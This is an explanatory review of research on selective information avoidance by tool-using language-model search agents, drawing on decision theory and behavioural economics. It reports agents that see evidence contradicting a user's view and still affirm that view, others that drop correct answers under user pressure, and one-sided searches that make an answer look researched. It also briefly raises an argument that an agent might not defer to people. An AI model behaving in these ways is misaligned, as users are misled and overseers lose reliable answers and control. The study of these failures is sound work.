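# Selective information avoidance by tool-using language model agents

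## What it means for a search agent to avoid information

A search agent is a language model that looks things up using tools, usually a search engine and a way to open pages. It works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing its next step, until it answers. The Deep Research products of OpenAI and Google work this way, as do many smaller systems.

Information avoidance is an older subject than search agents. Economists and psychologists use the term for people who decline readily available information, such as investors who don't log in to their accounts after the market has fallen, or patients who never go back for a test result. Avoidance is a practical worry with search agents because an agent that picks its own sources also determines which evidence it never sees. If it stops looking whenever the evidence contradicts what it already believes, its answer will look researched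 but be no better than its first guess. Researchers have run controlled experiments on this since 2025, but an agent can miss a page for many reasons, most of which don't involve avoidance, so the definition of avoidance is important.

### The search loop

In an invented example, a town closed Harbour Street to cars three years ago, and a user asks an agent whether the closure hurt the shops there. The agent writes a query and gets back a list of results, each with a title and a line or two of text. In one, the council reports that more people walk down the street than before. In another, a newspaper interviews a cheerful café owner. Further down is a page from the traders' association with the headline "Harbour Street takings down a fifth since closure". The agent opens the council's page, reasons for a few lines about what it has learned, and then either searches again or writes its answer.

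Real agents take the same steps. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its web search tool can search, open a page and find something within a page. Microsoft's documentation distinguishes this kind of search from a simpler mode, in which the model passes the user's question straight to the search engine and answers from the top results. A model in the simpler mode makes no choices about evidence, so avoidance is hardly an issue. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a typical research set-up, in which the agent reasons before each action, can search Wikipedia up to four times, and answers when it judges the evidence sufficient. Each new query depends on everything the agent has read so far, so an early result can influence later ones. Searches outside the laboratory are also short. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that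 agents had sent to one research search service, and found that over 90% of multi-query sessions had ten steps or fewer.

An agent's prior is what it believes before it searches. Some of that comes from training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that one model could answer 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, without tools. A prior can also come from the user, and experimenters often plant one on purpose, which makes it a seeded hypothesis. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had a simulated user add "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure". In another condition, they asked the agent to state its first guess before it searched and used that guess as the prior.

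Contrary evidence counts against the agent's current leading answer, and may or may not be true. The traders' page is contrary evidence for an agent that starts out thinking street closures are good for trade, while the council's page is contrary evidence for an agent that starts from the opposite view.

### Where contrary evidence drops out

The traders' page can change the answer only if it appears in the search results (surfaced), the agent reads it in full (opened), and the agent takes it into account when answering (used). The agent also has to stop searching at a sensible moment.

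An agent is not responsible for much of the information it fails to find. In the *Bridge Evidence* set-up, the search engine finds fifty paragraphs per query and passes on ten, so the agent never sees the other forty. But the agent does write the queries, and if it searches for "Harbour Street footfall increase", it will mostly see pages about increases. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared, and for every model, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. Repetition on the web also makes primary evidence harder to reach. In the experiments of *EchoSpec* (2026), three agents reached it in 53–72% of runs when one page made a competing claim, but in only 20–31% when eight pages repeated the claim, because the copies filled the top results and the search ended early.

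An agent can also find a page in its search results and not open it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) reminded agents of a wrong answer they had given earlier, then placed a page containing the right answer at the top of the first results. Nemotron, a small open model from Nvidia, opened a decisive source in 46% of those runs, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 did so in 36%. Without the reminder, the same agents did about as badly, at 38% and 40%, on about 25 questions each. They leave pages unopened in general, not only when a page contradicts an answer they have been reminded of.

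Some systems screen search results before reading them. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant for small research groups, warns that if the screener rejects a relevant paper that the search found, readers of the finished document cannot tell.

An agent may open a page and still not use what it finds there. *LiveBrowseComp* counted retrieved evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. None of the four models it reports on used even a third of the supporting evidence it retrieved. An agent can also stop too soon, after reading the council's page but with the traders' page still on the list, or keep searching when it already has the evidence it needs. When Pagadala and colleagues put the decisive passage directly into Nemotron's context, the text available to the model, it kept searching in 19 of 51 runs until it hit its limit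 of 20 rounds and then returned no answer.

Determining which of these happened requires the trace, the record of the agent's queries, results, reasoning and answer in one run. Pagadala and colleagues recommend that it also include the pages opened, the exact passages that reached the model, and the reason the run ended. Ordinary search logs contain much less. Ning and colleagues had the queries and could reconstruct the results, but they had no record of clicks, because agents don't produce them, and so could not tell what the agent had found useful. *MuninAI* records for each citation whether the system read the full text, the abstract or only a snippet. This is easy to add and would reveal many cases where an agent did not open a page.

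### Avoidance in people

A trace shows where evidence was lost, but not whether the loss should be called avoidance. Economists have worked on that question longest. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) set two conditions for what they call active avoidance. The person must know that the information is available, and must either have free access to it or be someone who would avoid it even if access were free.

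A person can know that information exists without knowing its content. A teacher who leaves the envelope of course ratings sealed can know that the students have filled them in without knowing whether they are good.

The condition about cost is harder to apply, because nearly all information takes at least some time to get. A person who skips an expensive medical test may be put off by the price, by dread of the result, or by both, and may cite the price as an excuse. The motive is clearer when people give up money to avoid information. Golman and colleagues report an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff in which 16% of participants gave up a $10 payment so as not to learn whether they carried the herpes virus HSV-2. Saving effort doesn't explain that choice. The cost condition also excludes "rational inattention", where someone skips information to save attention for better uses, because information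 that takes up scarce attention isn't free.

Not looking is only one way to do it. Golman and colleagues list five forms:

- Physical avoidance: not reading the newspaper, not having the conversation.
- Inattention: having the information at hand and not attending to it. In experiments from 1967, Brock and Balloun played speeches through static that listeners could clear by pressing a button. Smokers pressed more for a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than for one affirming it.
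- Biased interpretation: taking the information in and refusing its plain implication. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed people two studies of the death penalty, and both supporters and opponents thought the study against their own side was the weaker one.
- Forgetting: letting unwelcome facts fade by never rehearsing them.
- Self-handicapping: picking tasks that are far too easy or too hard, so that the result reveals nothing about one's ability.

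Most of these have some counterpart in an agent. Physical avoidance corresponds to never writing a query or never opening a page, and inattention and biased interpretation correspond to opening evidence and failing to use it. An agent can also forget, because long research runs pass their findings along in summaries. In *MuninAI*, quotations are turned into notes, then draft sections, then a finished document. Something is lost at each step, so a contrary finding could easily go missing, though whether contrary findings go missing more often than others is a separate question. Self-handicapping has no obvious equivalent in a search for facts about a street.

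Some information scientists think this approach defines avoidance too narrowly and is too critical of it. In *Information avoidance*, Hicks, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) define avoidance as any practice that moderates a person's contact with information, including filtering for relevance or quality and "satisficing" (settling for something good enough). They object that researchers treat avoidance as a defect when it is often sensible. Their definition is too broad to be useful for agents, because an agent that reads five results out of fifty would be avoiding information, and so would every other useful agent. But their objection seems right. If the traders' association had a record of making up its figures, an agent that knew this would be sensible not to open its page.

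### Four agents that missed the traders' figures

Suppose four agents all tell the user that the closure did not harm the shops, even though the traders' figures were good evidence that it did.

One of them never learned that the page existed, because the search engine didn't list it. This is ignorance, which fails the condition about knowing. The case is less clear if the agent's own queries kept the page out of the results. Any agent that thought briefly about the question would expect the traders to have published something, much as the teacher knows that the ratings are in the envelope, so never searching for the traders' side is closer to leaving the envelope sealed.

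Another agent may miss a page because it runs out of budget before reaching it. We can test whether a model would have looked without that constraint by running it again with the constraint removed. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, gave four models the choice of launching a product immediately for 100 points or inspecting safety evidence first. When inspection deducted no points and created no obligations, all four inspected every time. When it deducted 60 points, Claude Opus 4.8 still inspected in 72% of runs, but GPT-5.5 fell to 33%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 32% and OpenAI's o3 to 18%. By the economists' test, the models were saving points rather than avoiding information, because they all inspected when no points were at stake.

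One result is harder to classify. Inspection was still free, but o3 inspected only 40% of the time when doing so brought a duty to fix any problem, which could delay or cancel the launch. The rate rose back to 86% when the duty remained without the threat of cancellation. Tafveez concludes that the threat to the payoff deterred the model far more than the burden of knowing did, which makes the possible cancellation a sort of penalty for inspecting.

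If an agent spends eight tool calls on the council's pages and none on the traders', its budget explains why it stopped at eight, but not why it spent them all on the council.

The agent that opened the traders' page noted the fall in takings in its reasoning, but told the user that all was well because the user had asked it to confirm this. This is sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them, and it happened after the agent had obtained the information. Pagadala and colleagues produced a similar effect without any search. They gave models passages containing the right answer while a user insisted on the model's own earlier wrong one. Accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points for Nemotron and 12.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. "Pleasing the user" doesn't fit every case, though. When gpt-oss lost an answer it otherwise got right, it declined to answer 34 times and gave in to the user 19 times.

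Sycophancy can also affect the search, if the user's opinion influences the queries. Xiao and Yu found that a wrong suggestion from the user could do serious damage, while the agent's own first guesses had smaller and less consistent effects. However, those guesses also differed in content and were not always wrong. Xiao and Yu accept that confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy could each explain the damage from users' suggestions. One run can show both sycophancy and avoidance, because sycophancy is a cause and avoidance is a pattern in the search.

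The last agent saw the headline "takings down a fifth" and didn't click. Golman and colleagues discuss almost exactly this case, a person who glances at a headline and skips the article, and say it could count as inattention or as physical avoidance. The agent certainly knew the page was there, but opening it would have used a tool call, and the headline already gave the main point. Even the nine-word snippets in Xiao and Yu's experiments often revealed which answer a document supported. Perhaps the agent weighed the headline and moved on, but a single run can't settle this. It would help to know how the same agent treats an agreeable headline at the same place in the list, when opening the page takes the same number of tool calls. If it keeps opening those pages and skipping the others, saving tool calls can't explain the difference.

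### A definition without feelings

Whether someone "knows" something and what they "would" do if looking were free are questions about a mind, and an agent's own explanations are a poor guide to the answers. Tafveez had another model classify the reasons that the four models gave for skipping the evidence. It classified none as deliberate ignorance and nearly all as calculations of expected value. But the explanations often omitted changes in presentation that had reversed the decision, and emphasized probabilities that had barely affected it. Tafveez claims to measure decisions and leaves open the question of hidden motives.

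The workable definition for agents is therefore behavioural. An agent avoids information when its search is one-sided in a way that cost and expected usefulness do not explain. A search is one-sided if the agent treats evidence differently depending on whether it agrees with the prior, whether in the queries it writes, the pages it opens, the weight it gives them or when it stops. Cost covers tool calls, time and any penalty for looking. Expected usefulness is what economists call the value of information, roughly how much the information should improve the decision. The definition does not require the agent to dread anything. The condition about knowing is weaker here: the evidence must have been within the agent's reach, either because the trace shows a headline it saw or because the same agent found the page in a matched run with the same tools and budget.

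Xiao and Yu ran that sort of comparison, changing only the user's suggestion and keeping the question, the documents and the limit of eight tool calls fixed. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a wrong suggestion reduced by 55.5 percentage points the share of runs in which contrary evidence surfaced, even though searching was no harder. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable change in the same test.

Even so, Luna's result may simply come from how the queries were worded. The search tool matched keywords, so an agent that merely repeated the suggested name in its query would retrieve pages containing that name. The behavioural definition doesn't distinguish this habit from a real reluctance to look, which is a weakness. A user asking about Harbour Street gets the same wrong answer either way, but anyone trying to fix the agent would need to find out the cause.

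## When it is rational to stop looking

Most of what a search agent leaves unread isn't worth reading. To judge whether a search was avoidant, we need to know when an agent that did not favor its current answer would have stopped. Decision theorists calculate this from the value of information, which also defines "expected usefulness" exactly.

### The value of a look

The value of information is how well an agent expects to do if it looks and then chooses, minus how well it expects to do if it chooses now:

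VOI = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here e is a possible result of looking, P(e) is the probability the agent gives it, and a is an action the agent could take. EU is the expected utility of an action, meaning its average payoff weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. In the first term, the agent chooses the best action for each result, while in the second it has to choose one action without knowing the result.

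Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives an example with two horses that are equally likely to win tomorrow's race. A bet on either pays $1 if the horse wins and loses $2 otherwise, so the sensible choice is not to bet, which is worth nothing. But one horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain and the other has a 3/4 chance in sunshine, and rain and sunshine are equally likely. A bettor who hears an accurate forecast will back the favoured horse and expect to make 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2, so the forecast is worth 25 cents. If the favoured horse had only a 60% chance, the bettor would still decline both bets, and the forecast would be worth nothing. Information is valuable in this sense only if some result would change what the agent does.

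### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has a negative value. Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. The proof needs five premises:

- The agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, both before and after it looks.
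- The agent updates by conditionalization, and is certain that it will. This means that after learning e, its confidence in a hypothesis equals the probability it previously gave that hypothesis on the supposition that e was true.
- Looking is free. It takes no money or time, and the agent has the same actions afterwards, with the same payoffs.
- Looking doesn't affect the facts that the payoffs depend on.
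- Exactly one of the possible results will occur, and the agent can tell which one it got.

The proof starts with the action the agent would choose without looking. After looking, the agent can still choose that action, and it will switch only if the result makes another action better in expectation. So it does at least as well after every possible result, and therefore at least as well on average. It does strictly better on average if there is any chance of a result that would make it switch. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that chooses the best tax regime for each state separately. It can't do worse than a government with one regime for the whole country, because it could have chosen that same regime everywhere.

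Good's theorem is about expected value. A true report will still sometimes mislead an agent into a worse answer than its first guess. But when searching takes no time or other resources, an agent that satisfies the theorem's premises never has a reason to prefer leaving a page unopened, even if the page contradicts its current answer.

### Free evidence that a rational agent might refuse

Neth rejects the premise that the agent is certain to update correctly. In one example, Ann can bet on the second of two flips of a coin that may be biased, and can see the first flip before she decides. If the first flip lands heads, she should think heads has a 2/3 chance on the second. A moderate bet, which wins or loses $1, would then be worth 1/3 of a dollar to her. But she suspects that she might overreact and become 90% confident. She would then take a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which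 is worth −$2 by her current probabilities. If the probability that she overreacts is ε, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is more than 1/7. Ann should then refuse to look, even though looking is free and the flip is relevant.

Even if Ann never actually overreacts, her doubt is enough to make it rational to refuse the information. Neth argues that such doubt is reasonable for anyone who has read about the gambler's fallacy or could suffer a stroke. Neth also proves that if an agent's errors are unrelated to which action is really best, any doubt about its own updating makes free information worth refusing in some possible decision. Under the same assumption, such doubt never makes information more valuable.

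Neth thinks AI agents could malfunction too. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) uses this to argue against the Off-Switch Game, a model in which AI agents always defer to people because they are uncertain what people want. An agent that doesn't value learning might not defer.

A search agent could have Ann's problem. If it tends to treat eight copies of a claim as eight independent sources, it may do better not to read the copies. But Ann is as wary of heads as she is of tails. Her kind of doubt would justify skipping only the pages that contradict the agent's current view if the agent had reason to think it overreacts to those pages in particular, perhaps because their writers are unusually good at manipulating readers.

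Ahmed and Salow question whether an agent can always tell what evidence it has. They imagine a clock with one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. A glance narrows the position down to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. If the hand is at an even number, two of the three are odd. So looking always supports the wrong answer about whether the position is odd or even. Someone offered two bets, one on each answer, each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if correct, would sensibly decline both before looking and would buy the losing one afterwards. The obvious objection is that a person who knows the set-up could work out the exact position from the three that remain. Ahmed and Salow reply that the viewer can't tell exactly which three remain. They admit this is disputed, but a supposed platitude like "look before you leap"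 shouldn't depend on a disputed theory of perception.

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, drop the premise about expected utility. They use Lara Buchak's theory, in which a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. In the standard example the function squares the probability, which shrinks every uncertain improvement.

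Suppose such an agent holds one of a hundred lottery tickets and must choose between two prize schemes. The safe scheme pays $1,000 whichever ticket the agent holds. The risky scheme pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. The agent values the risky scheme at 0.99² × $1,000 + 0.10² × $1,000, or about $990, so it prefers the safe one. Someone then offers to tell it, for free, whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If the answer is yes, the agent will value the risky scheme at (10/11)² × $2,000, or about $1,653, and take it. If the answer is no, both schemes pay $1,000. Hearing the answer is therefore equivalent to taking the risky scheme, so the agent would rather not hear it. The argument assumes that the agent can't commit to the safe scheme in advance.

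Buchak suggested that refusing evidence might be sensible in practice and still be a failure of inquiry. Campbell-Moore and Salow show that even an agent that cares only about the accuracy of its beliefs can prefer to avoid evidence. In their example, an agent with the p² weighting is 65% confident of a claim, and the evidence will move its confidence to either 70% or 60%. The agent would rather not look, because there is a 45% chance that the evidence will move it away from the truth. Their result covers only evidence that would change the agent's confidence slightly, so it doesn't justify ignoring a decisive document. They leave open whether avoiding evidence can be acceptable or whether this sort of caution is irrational.

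The exception for cautious agents does not apply to plain question answering, where an answer is simply right or wrong. The only improvement to weight is the one from wrong to right, and its weight rises with the chance of being right. A cautious agent therefore prefers the option with the highest chance of being right, just as a neutral agent does, and free evidence never lowers that chance. Caution can matter when there is an outcome in between, such as partial credit for "I don't know".

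### A search that seems pointless one step at a time

Real searches use resources, so looking is rational only when its benefit outweighs the resources used. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to a hypothesis H. It scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It can run independent tests, each of which is correct 75% of the time.

Without testing, the agent answers "H" and expects 0.8. A contrary result is three times as likely if H is false as if H is true, so each one divides the odds on H by three. One contrary result reduces the odds from 4:1 to 4:3, a probability of 0.571. The agent would still answer "H", as it would after a supporting result, so a single test is worth nothing.

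A second contrary result would lower the probability of H to 0.308, and the agent would switch. The chance of two contrary results is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 0.75² = 0.1625, and switching then raises the chance of being right from 0.308 to 0.692. The option of a second test after a first contrary result is therefore worth 0.1625 × 0.385, or 0.0625. The agent always runs the first test and runs the second only if the first is contrary, which happens 35% of the time, so it expects to run 1.35 tests. Testing is worthwhile if each test lowers the agent's utility by less than 0.0625/1.35, or about 0.046.

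Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, define a search agent's aim as success minus a penalty for its actions, and say that the best agent stops when the next action's expected gain is smaller than its penalty. They conjecture that real models stop earlier. Their rule works only if the gain includes what the next action makes possible. An agent that looks just one step ahead will assign a test no value and skip it even if the penalty is only 0.001. To an observer, the agent will seem to be protecting its answer from contrary evidence, but it skips the test only because it doesn't look further ahead.

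Overconfidence also shortens the search. This is how belief in H falls from two starting points:

| Contrary results in a row | Prior of 0.8 | Prior of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.679 |
| 3 | 0.129 | 0.413 |

At a prior of 0.95, it takes three contrary results in a row to change the answer. That is so unlikely that a plan to run up to three tests is worth only 0.00625. Testing is worthwhile only if each test costs less than about 0.0046, a tenth of the earlier limit.

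If the agent's 0.95 confidence is accurate, it is right to stop. If it is actually right only 80% of the time at that confidence, it will skip tests that are worth running. Stopping is still rational by its own estimate, so whether its search counts as avoidance depends on whether one calculates the expected usefulness of further tests from the agent's probabilities or from its actual accuracy. If one uses the agent's probabilities, its only fault is overconfidence, and making it read more varied sources would widen its search without correcting that fault.

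### Stopping rules

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied how to decide between two hypotheses when observations arrive one at a time. His sequential test sets an upper and a lower limit on the evidence for one hypothesis against the other. The tester keeps observing while the evidence lies between the limits and stops as soon as it reaches either one.

Suppose the agent with a prior of 0.8 can run as many tests as it likes, each of which subtracts 0.05 from its payoff. A plan limited to two tests isn't worthwhile, but an open-ended one is. The best rule is to stop when belief in H reaches 0.923 or falls to 0.129. One supporting result is enough to reach the upper limit, while the lower limit requires three more contrary results than supporting ones. The agent will therefore answer after a single supporting result in 65% of its searches. This pattern follows entirely from the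 starting belief and the deduction per test, though someone reading the traces might suspect bias. Unlike an avoider, the agent searches for longer when the first result is contrary.

Wald's problem has one stream of evidence. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, studied the problem of searching several places, now known as Pandora's box. Each box contains an unknown prize and costs something to open. The searcher knows the odds for each box and can keep the best prize found.

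Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value, z. A searcher who already had a prize worth z would exactly break even by opening the box, because the cost of opening it equals the expected amount by which its prize exceeds z, counting the excess as zero when the prize is smaller. The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops when the best prize so far is at least as large as every remaining reservation value.

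The searcher should sometimes start with the box that has the lower average prize. Suppose that each box costs £5 to open. Box A contains £40 or £60 with equal probability, so its average prize is £50. Box B contains £100 with probability 0.3 and is otherwise empty, so its average prize is £30. But A's reservation value is £50 and B's is about £83, so the searcher should open B first. A searcher who opened A first would go on to open B whatever A contained, whereas finding £100 in B would end the search. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) describes a similar pair, in which the box to open second has the higher average, the lower cost and the lower variance.

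A page that will probably be useless can therefore still be the right one for a search agent to open first. Weitzman assumes that the boxes are independent, which is roughly true when an agent compares unrelated products. His rule applies less well when an agent reads several pages about the same street, because each page changes what the agent should expect from the next.

Weitzman's searcher also has to open a box before taking its prize. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) lets the searcher take a box unopened, much as an agent can answer without checking. Taking an unopened box saves the inspection cost but risks a disappointing prize, and having this option can change the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested a small language model on a variant of this game. The model played optimally in 94%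 of cases when it was told the probabilities, and in 23% when it was not.

### Why a rational reader might prefer friendly sources

*Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2019) shows that an agent's best way to look for contrary evidence can be to read only sources on its own side, even though this seems to be the clearest case of avoidance.

In their model, a reader must decide which of two states of the world is true, and can divide attention between two biased sources. Each source nearly always favours its own side. It sometimes favours the other side, but only when that side is right. Agreement from a friendly source is therefore weak evidence, but a contrary report from it is conclusive. On Harbour Street, an agent that thinks the closure did no harm might therefore read the council's reports. The council will usually call its own scheme a success, so a council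 report that takings have fallen would settle the question.

Suppose the reader is 80% confident in an answer and has time to check one source, and that a source on the wrong side reveals this 85% of the time. A friendly source, meaning one on the reader's side, will expose a mistaken belief in 17% of all cases (0.85 × 0.2). Otherwise the reader keeps the original answer, and is right 97% of the time overall. An opposing source would confirm the reader's belief in 68% of cases (0.85 × 0.8). In the other 32% the reader would switch, often wrongly, and overall accuracy would be only 88%. The friendly source is better because, when it reveals no error, the reader keeps the answer that was likelier to begin with.

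With more time, the choice depends on how confident the reader is. In an example with up to two looks, Che and Mierendorff set a payoff of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, and subtract 0.125 for each look. A reader more than 93% confident should decide immediately. Between 73% and 93%, the reader should consult the friendly source once and then decide. Between 50% and 73%, the reader should start with the opposing source. If it fails to confirm the reader's belief, the reader becomes less sure and can use the second look. At 70% confidence, starting with the opposing source raises accuracy from 95.5% to 98.4% but makes the search longer on average.

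The full model does not fix the number of looks, and its results depend on how burdensome searching is. If it is very burdensome, nobody should search. If it is moderately burdensome, readers who search at all should use friendly sources. If it is only slightly burdensome, fairly confident readers should still use friendly sources, while uncertain readers should start with opposing sources and continue until they find conclusive evidence. Che and Mierendorff point out that the confident readers end up in an echo chamber. They grow surer with each uneventful report, until they stop without ever having found proof. They decide faster than the uncertain readers and are wrong more often, but their strategy is still rational given the burden of searching.

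This defence of one-sided reading works only if friendly sources sometimes report against their own side, and if the reader knows how often. In the one-look example, agreement from the friendly source should raise the reader's confidence from 80% to 96%, because the source would probably have exposed an error. If the council would admit to a failure only 10% of the time, its agreement should raise an agent's confidence to just under 82%, and an agent that raises it to 96% will stop looking far too early.

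## Economic models of avoiding useful information

So far, we have considered beliefs only for their effect on decisions. Economists who study information avoidance assume that people also care about the beliefs themselves. For example, someone may simply enjoy thinking they are healthy. Learning something true and useful can then make a person worse off, even if it takes no money or effort.

### Utility from beliefs

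The simplest version adds a term to the utility function:

U = u(a, s) + w × f(p)

Here u(a, s) is the payoff from action a when the true state is s, and p is the probability the person gives to the state they hope is true. The function f measures how pleasant that belief is, and w is the weight on that pleasure. Standard theory sets w to zero.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 64% chance that she doesn't have a certain disease. She has to plan her next ten years, and a plan that suits her actual health is worth 10, while the wrong plan is worth nothing. Without a test, she plans for good health, for an expected value of 6.4. A free and perfectly accurate test would guarantee the right plan, so its value of information is 3.6.

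If her belief also gives her peace of mind worth 30 × √p, that peace of mind is worth 30 × 0.8, or 24, without the test. If she takes the test, it will be worth 30 with probability 0.64 and zero otherwise, an average of 19.2. The test adds 3.6 to the value of her planning but takes 4.8 from her peace of mind, so she refuses it.

The refusal depends on the square root being concave. It flattens as it rises, so bad news takes away more than good news adds. If the belief were worth 30 × p instead, the term would average 19.2 with or without the test, because her belief after the test will on average equal her belief before it, and she would take the test. Good's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that getting information doesn't change the payoffs, and her belief is part of the payoff.

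However, Golman and colleagues point out that a concave f implies people should avoid almost any information that doesn't help them decide something. In an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter (2010), participants instead paid to learn facts that could not change which choice was best. A researcher who is free to choose f can explain either behaviour after the event, so the theory is only useful with separate evidence about what people enjoy or dread believing.

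### Dread and pleasant overconfidence

In Caplin and Leahy's model (2001), people get utility from feelings about the future, such as anxiety and hope. A patient may refuse a diagnosis because it would bring years of worry. In a similar model by Kőszegi (2003), patients are less likely to seek a diagnosis when the possible disease is more serious. Ganguly and Tasoff's herpes experiment fits this model, since 16% of participants gave up $10 to avoid an HSV-2 result, but only 5% did so for HSV-1, which most considered less serious.

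People may still want information they dread if it is useful enough. Golman and colleagues describe a study by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi (2004) in which 33–47% of people wanted a genetic test for an untreatable condition, and 80–93% wanted it when there was a treatment. In the formula, treatment raises the payoff from the decision enough to outweigh the loss from the belief.

Outside the laboratory, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) found that investors logged in to their retirement accounts more often on days when the market had risen, a pattern known as the ostrich effect. But *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) shows that investors who care only about making good decisions could also check less after bad news if checking takes effort. Weekend logins are harder to explain that way. Markets are closed, so a second login on a weekend reveals nothing new, yet Sicherman and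 colleagues (2016) found that investors made more of these repeat logins when the market was up. The pattern was even stronger than on weekdays. At least some investors seem to look because they enjoy good news.

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) go further and let people choose their beliefs to some extent. Leahy (2017) says that a model of wishful thinking must give people a reason to care about their beliefs beyond accuracy, and a constraint that stops them from believing whatever they like. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the constraint is that false beliefs lead to bad decisions. The woman in the example could raise the value of her belief from 24 to 30 by convincing herself that she is certainly healthy. Her decision would be no worse, because she was already planning for good health. She would then see no point in the test.

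This model fits the evidence on Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that cuts healthy life expectancy to about age 50. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2011) used data on about 1,000 Americans at risk, according to CNN (2016). The genetic test is perfectly predictive and takes little time or money, but fewer than 10% of people at risk take it before they have symptoms. Oster and colleagues found that untested people underestimated their risk and made decisions about children, savings and work as if they didn't have the disease. If dread were their only reason for avoiding the test, they would know their true risk and plan for both possibilities.

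### Ignorance as self-control and as an excuse

People can also avoid information because of what they would do with it. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) consider a nonsmoker who overestimates the health risks of smoking. Accurate figures might tempt this person to start, so it may be wise not to look them up. Explaining this choice requires no belief term, because the nonsmoker distrusts a future decision, much as Ann distrusted her future reaction to the coin.

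Golman and colleagues report an experiment by Woolley and Risen (2015) that tests this motive. Museum visitors could accept a free bet on a student's grade, and could find out how much it would pay before deciding. 57.8% declined to see the amount when the bet paid out if the student did badly, compared with 42.9% when it paid out if the student did well. Many visitors apparently disliked betting against the student and didn't want a large prize to change their minds.

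Ignorance can also help someone keep working. Huck, Szech and Wenner (2015) gave participants a tedious job that paid either €1 or €0.10 per task, and 31.6% of those offered the choice declined to learn their rate beforehand. Those who declined performed as well as people who knew they had the high rate and much better than people who knew they had the low one.

People also use ignorance as a moral excuse, or "moral wiggle room". Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) studied this with a game in which a player gets 6 from option A and 5 from option B. In one state of the world, another person gets 1 if the player chooses A and 5 if the player chooses B. In the other state these amounts are swapped, so A is better for both. Players could find out the state privately and for free, but only 56% did, and more players chose A than when everyone saw the payoffs. In an article for the Society for Personality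 and Social Psychology, Vu describes similar findings. When participants knew the consequences, 55% chose the generous option, but when they had to choose whether to know, 40% stayed ignorant and only 39% were generous.

In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, much of the apparent avoidance was inaction rather than a wish for an excuse. When players had to click to become informed, 45% stayed ignorant. This fell to 25% when they had to click either way, and to 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. This is a serious problem for applying these results to search agents, since an agent has to act to open a page but not to leave it closed.

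### Beliefs and preferences in language models

A belief-based motive can lead an agent to avoid information only if the agent has beliefs, has preferences about them, and foresees how looking at the information would change those beliefs.

There is decent evidence that language models have beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single number from a model's answers, treated it as a degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They concluded that highly capable models can usefully be described as holding beliefs.

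The evidence for preferences is more mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that more capable models more often choose the outcomes to which they assign the highest utility. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes to the choices of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. But it found a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, so a consistent stated preference may not motivate an agent to act. The outcomes in that study concerned religions, animals, countries and policies, so its results don't show whether a model would rather be confident than doubtful.

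Foresight looks like the weakest premise. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) tested five models on short stories in which the agent can read records and then travel back in time to change something, but can't change what it has read. In one story, a dance needs a golden dragon head that was probably left behind in a hall. If the agent reads a notice about where to send the dancers but doesn't look at a photo of the hall, it can go back and load the head onto the van, and is certain to succeed. If it looks at the photo first, its chance of success falls to 30%, because the photo will probably show the head still in the hall, and the agent will then be unable to move it.

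DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record in only 4% of runs on such stories, but the other four models read it in 28–72%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read it more often under this rule (56%) than when reading was harmless (41%), and its success rate was 67%, compared with 91% for the best strategy. Adding a sentence under every record warning that reading it could make some changes impossible reduced harmful reads to 1% for Sonnet, 3% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 6% for GPT-6 Luna. These models can consider the consequences of reading a record, but they often don't without a reminder. They probably don't routinely foresee the much subtler effect of a web page on their own confidence.

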